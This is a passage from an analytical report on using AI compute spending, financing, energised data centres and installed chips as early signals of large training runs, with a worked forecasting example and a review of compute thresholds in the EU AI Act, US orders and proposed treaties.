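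Access to loans could matter more. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and the evidence supports that conclusion for 2027. But lenders supplied only $4.5 billion of the TPU debt without a supplier's guarantee. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW by 2028. If Broadcom backed all of that capacity on similar terms, its guarantees could approach $580 billion, although they would shrink as developers repaid the loans.

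Nvidia has taken on similar risks, with guarantees that now total up to $118 billion, mostly for OpenAI's Ohio campus. Suppliers would have to honor these guarantees if developers could not pay their rent, which is also when demand for the suppliers' chips would be weakest. Financing is therefore more likely to limit training compute around 2029 or 2030 than in 2027, and the limit would probably come suddenly.

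### Does the 2024 estimate still hold?

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, assuming 8-bit numbers and about three times Llama 3.1 405B's training time. Under those assumptions, each H100e would do about four times as much work as in the scenarios above. A quarter of the leading developer's fleet in 2030 could then do 3.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if commitments are met on time, 2.1 × 10²⁹ if they slip by a year, and 2.3 × 10²⁹ if spending stays flat. All three figures exceed Epoch AI's estimate, the last two only slightly.

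It is less reliable as a forecast of what developers will do. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy about 17 million H100e for 200 days, whereas GPT-4.5's training probably took 90 to 165 days. Epoch AI itself doubted that runs would last longer than a year, because developers want to adopt better methods as they appear. In a 100-day run using 8-bit numbers, a quarter of the fleet would perform only 1.0 to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, depending on the scenario.

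The study examined four limits, and the evidence on power has changed the most since then. Epoch AI expected about 30 GW to be available for AI data centers in the US by 2030. It assumed that the largest company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share for one run, which gives 8 GW. Epoch AI's database covers 15.7 GW. If the sites it misses have similar chips, the worldwide total is already around 34 GW, with a plausible range of 20 to 52 GW.

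Epoch AI estimated that one run in 2030 could use about 100 million H100e, with a range of 20 to 400 million. The higher on-time figure above uses 85 million. Even with communication delays between chips, a run could reach at least 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than any scenario needs.

Data is the least certain of the four constraints. Epoch AI estimates that the available data could support training runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP, so at the low end developers would run out of useful training material before reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Spending plans don't help narrow that range. Epoch AI thought data written by AI models could raise it substantially, but called this speculation.

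## What decisions can the signal support?

Preparing for a larger model can take longer than training it. A research group may need months to build tests for dangerous abilities, a funder may need a year to find and hire a new team, and a legislature usually needs longer still. If they wait for the model's release, they start too late. They can instead choose a trigger, an observation that they decide in advance will change their plans. For example, a funder might decide now to double its testing budget once any developer has a million H100e at one site. Choosing the trigger early makes it harder to find reasons to delay later.

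### Spending also follows earlier models

Spending leads compute, but it also follows earlier AI progress, because budgets depend on how well earlier models sold. Hyperscaler capex did not jump until 2024, the year after OpenAI released GPT-4, and by June 2026 it was four times its level at that release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

At individual companies, demand also rose before new spending commitments. Google Cloud's revenue grew 63% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and its backlog of signed orders nearly doubled in three months to $462 billion. InfoCom's *Πάνω από 1 τρισ. δολάρια οι δαπάνες για τεχνητή νοημοσύνη το 2027* (2026) reports that Alphabet raised its capex plans and that its finance chief said the increase was to meet strong demand. Anthropic's revenue went from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, according to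 The Decoder, and the company signed most of its compute contracts after that.

According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei has to size those contracts by guessing revenue one to two years ahead. He said tenfold growth every year would have justified about $1 trillion of compute, but he would not buy that much because the company would go bankrupt if revenue reached only $800 billion or if the growth came a year late. Anthropic's commitments are therefore its revenue forecast minus a large safety margin. The forecast starts from last year's sales, but it also reflects what the company knows about models it hasn't released.

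A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who has already raised an estimate of training compute because of a strong new model and fast revenue growth should not raise it by the full amount again when capex goes up the same quarter. Only the spending beyond what sales would have predicted is new information. Analysts have been surprised by capex. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* finds that their average forecast of fiscal 2027 capex at five hyperscalers has risen 183% since they first made it, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. But those analysts have underestimated capex every year of the boom, so much of the 183% comes from their forecasting errors.

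### Why more compute does not set a date

Better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and multiply training compute by the efficiency gain to get "effective compute". Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) ran small experiments with old and new methods and extrapolated to larger scales. *The Price of Progress* (2025) worked backward from falling prices for running open models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted statistical models to the test scores and training compute of existing AI models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI,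 a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, measured how fast the lowest training cost for each level of ability falls.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, converted by Epoch AI | 2.2-fold | not given |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3-fold | not given |
| Whitfill and colleagues | about 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
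| Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | about 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI's expectation for the next year | about 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The estimates of algorithmic progress measure somewhat different things, but the spread between them matters for forecasting dates. Suppose an ability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and training compute grows fourfold a year. With a threefold annual algorithmic gain, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and reaches that level in 2.8 years. With a tenfold gain, it takes 1.9 years. If training compute grew only twofold a year, a severe slowdown, the threefold case would take 3.9 years. Uncertainty about the algorithmic rate therefore changes the estimated date by about as much as a severe slowdown in spending growth would.

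Compute and algorithmic progress may not be independent. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over an older design the more compute they used. Epoch AI reads their results as a 6-fold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Two changes whose advantage grows with compute account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the same holds at the frontier, better algorithms mainly help developers that also scale up, and spending matters more than the table suggests. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating them to 10²³, which is still thousands of times less than Grok 4 used.

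Experiments need compute too, and they take most of a frontier developer's R&D budget. Whitfill and colleagues built this into a forecast of "time horizon", a measure from the research organization METR of how long a software task an AI system can complete half the time, counted in human working hours. Their argument has three steps:

1. Time horizon depends on effective compute.
2. Algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute spent on experiments.
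3. Both R&D compute and time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so one growth rate must be proportional to the other.

If the growth of time horizon is proportional to the growth of R&D compute, halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, growth slows from about 2028, so AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

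This is the most direct way to estimate a date from a budget, but it rests on a strong assumption. The link to compute may loosen if AI systems start to speed up research and labor stops being scarce, and the model rules this out. OpenAI's projections have also risen since. The steady trend may already have broken, since Ho and colleagues found that frontier models began improving nearly twice as fast around April 2024.

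Changes in how developers use compute can break the link between training compute and ability for a single model. Ho and colleagues rate models on a single scale of ability, on which the frontier rises about 0.55 points a year. GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of about a year of progress, although GPT-5 very likely used less training compute. GPT-5 also beats Grok 4, the largest known training run, which scores 2.51. A trigger set to fire at a record training run would not have fired for GPT-5.

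### Five candidate triggers

The table compares triggers by how long before a run could start they would give warning.

| Trigger | Warning time | Risk of a false alarm | Ease of distortion | Public visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline announcement | Six months to six years | High, especially before construction starts | Easy, with "up to" figures and power plants counted as computers | Very high |
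| Capex guidance | Up to about two years | Low for total spending, high for any one developer's run | Moderate, since prices and lease accounting change it | High, every quarter |
| Non-cancellable contract | One to two years, sometimes longer | Moderate, from late delivery or a buyer that cannot pay | Hard to fake, easy to misread | Low unless the buyer publishes accounts |
| Energised site | Weeks to months | Moderate, since it may serve customers | Hard, if outsiders check the owner's claim | Good for the largest US sites, poor elsewhere |
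| Chips installed for one developer | Days to weeks | Lowest, but not zero | Hard | Low, mostly outside estimates |

Spending guidance gives earlier warning of new capacity at some companies than at others. Mreža's *Google, Amazon, Meta i Microsoft mogli bi dodati do 34 GW* relays a Morgan Stanley estimate that at least half of what Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend in 2026 will become capacity in 2027 or later, compared with about 10% for Google. A jump in Google's guidance may therefore reflect chips that will start running soon, while a jump in Amazon's partly reflects capacity that will arrive the following year or later.

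Press reports can also set off a guidance trigger by mistake. In October 2026 udn wrote that Alphabet expected its 2027 capex to exceed $300 billion. The finance chief it quoted had promised only a significant increase, with details to follow. The $300 billion probably came from analysts, whose average forecast was $301 billion, according to Mint. The trigger should therefore specify which document counts, such as the company's own results statement.

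Guidance and contracts also depend on continued borrowing. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's estimate that the four largest hyperscalers will spend $600 billion more through 2028 than their businesses generate. A fall in lending could therefore set off false alarms at several companies at once.

Even installed chips can pass from one developer to another within months, as those at Colossus 1 did. SpaceX has also struggled to free its own chips for training. According to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*, Elon Musk said the company had tried to move inference to other providers but found no capacity available. A count of SpaceX's chips would have overstated the compute it had available for training.

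### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster initially sees a 40% chance that a particular developer will, within two years, start a training run ten times larger than its largest so far. These numbers are illustrative.

A tenfold increase in training compute over two years does not require ten times the chips, because training runs are also getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. At that rate their length doubles in two years, and the remaining fivefold increase must come from other sources. The trend can't continue much further, because runs longer than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile, and Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027.

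To update, the forecaster asks how likely each observation would be if the run were coming and if it were not. The ratio of those two chances multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the run is coming ÷ chance if it is not)

| Observation | If the run is coming | If it is not | Ratio | Estimate afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 40% |
| The developer announces a gigawatt campus | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 47% |
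| A year later the campus is energised, with the developer as its confirmed user | 60% | 15% | 4 | 78% |

The announcement of a large campus has a likelihood ratio near 1 as evidence of a planned large training run, because frontier developers announce such campuses whether or not they plan a large run. An energised site is stronger evidence because it is much rarer when developers don't plan a large run. It still isn't proof, since the developer may use the site to serve customers. A large run could also happen without such a site if the developer links several smaller ones.

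The announcement raises the estimate by 7 percentage points and the energised site raises it by 31. It would take almost five independent announcements to move the odds as far as the one site does, and repeated announcements of the same campus are not independent. If nothing is running after a year, the estimate falls from 47% to 29%, below where it started. If the site opens but nobody knows who will use it, the likelihood ratio might be only 2, which would put the estimate at 64%.

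The stronger evidence, an energised site, arrives after half of the two years has passed, so when to act depends on the cost of acting. Acting makes sense when the chance of the training run exceeds the cost of the action divided by the loss it would prevent. An action that costs a fifth of that loss, perhaps designing new tests, is worth taking at the initial 40% chance, while one that costs 60% of it should wait until the site is energised. Many expensive actions also take so long that waiting for the site leaves too little time. A funder can sometimes reduce this problem by paying early for a cheap first stage, such as recruiting, and releasing the rest of the money when the site opens.

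### Forecasts and laws that rely on compute

Compute-based forecasts already use this kind of signal to estimate dates. In AI 2027's compute forecast, the leading company's compute grows 40-fold by December 2027, or 3.4-fold a year. That rate combines 2.25-fold yearly growth in the world's stock of AI compute with a 1.5-fold yearly rise in the leader's share. In 2025 the stock of chips roughly tripled and OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold, so the forecast has been too low so far.

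Governments have mostly used training compute as a threshold, a level above which a developer has extra duties.

| Measure | Threshold | What it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Training a general-purpose model, which the Act then presumes to pose systemic risk | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reporting of training runs | Revoked |
| The same order | 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast networking | Reporting of large clusters | Revoked |
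| California's SB 1047 | $100 million | Cost of training | Vetoed |

Ansari (2026) gives the status of the first two in *Beyond Training*. The cluster rule appears in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and the cost threshold appears in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

The cluster rule is the closest the law has come to treating a data center as an early signal, because it was based on a site's computing capacity, before anyone trained a model there. The threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 now has 15 times that. Some proposed treaties go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which set limits. Those four would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and two of them would also ban clusters above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

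At today's scale, spending gives little warning that a developer will cross the older thresholds. On the assumptions used throughout, a one-gigawatt site does 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine hours and 10²⁶ in under four days. If the developer owns the site, the 10²⁶ run costs roughly $86 million, close to SB 1047's figure, and the 10²⁵ run costs under $9 million. These estimates exclude experiments, and renting would cost more, but they weaken one argument for compute thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favored thresholds because they would burden only the few companies able to carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. That remains true of the largest runs, but far more companies can afford 10²⁵ FLOP.

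Spending data could help regulators decide where to move a training-compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can revise its threshold without a new law. Spending commitments for 2027 and 2028 indicate how quickly a new threshold would go out of date.

Critics doubt that compute is the right thing to measure. Ansari cites Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and Pistillo and Villalobos, who list ways to stay under a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and using more compute during inference. Ansari adds that none of the thresholds covers inference. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no regime has an independent way to check the compute that developers report. Companies' own safety rules mostly use capability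 thresholds, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

Defenders reply that compute, unlike capability, can be measured before a model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges that any threshold is a compromise between what matters and what regulators can measure, and Ansari would keep compute as a first screen. The critics' objections apply more strongly to spending, which is one step further from capability. They matter less when the trigger only prompts someone to look. A false alarm wastes some staff time if a new site leads a government institute to ask the developer for early access. But if a new site automatically halts a training run, a false alarm delays the developer by months, and companies have a strong reason to hide their sites.
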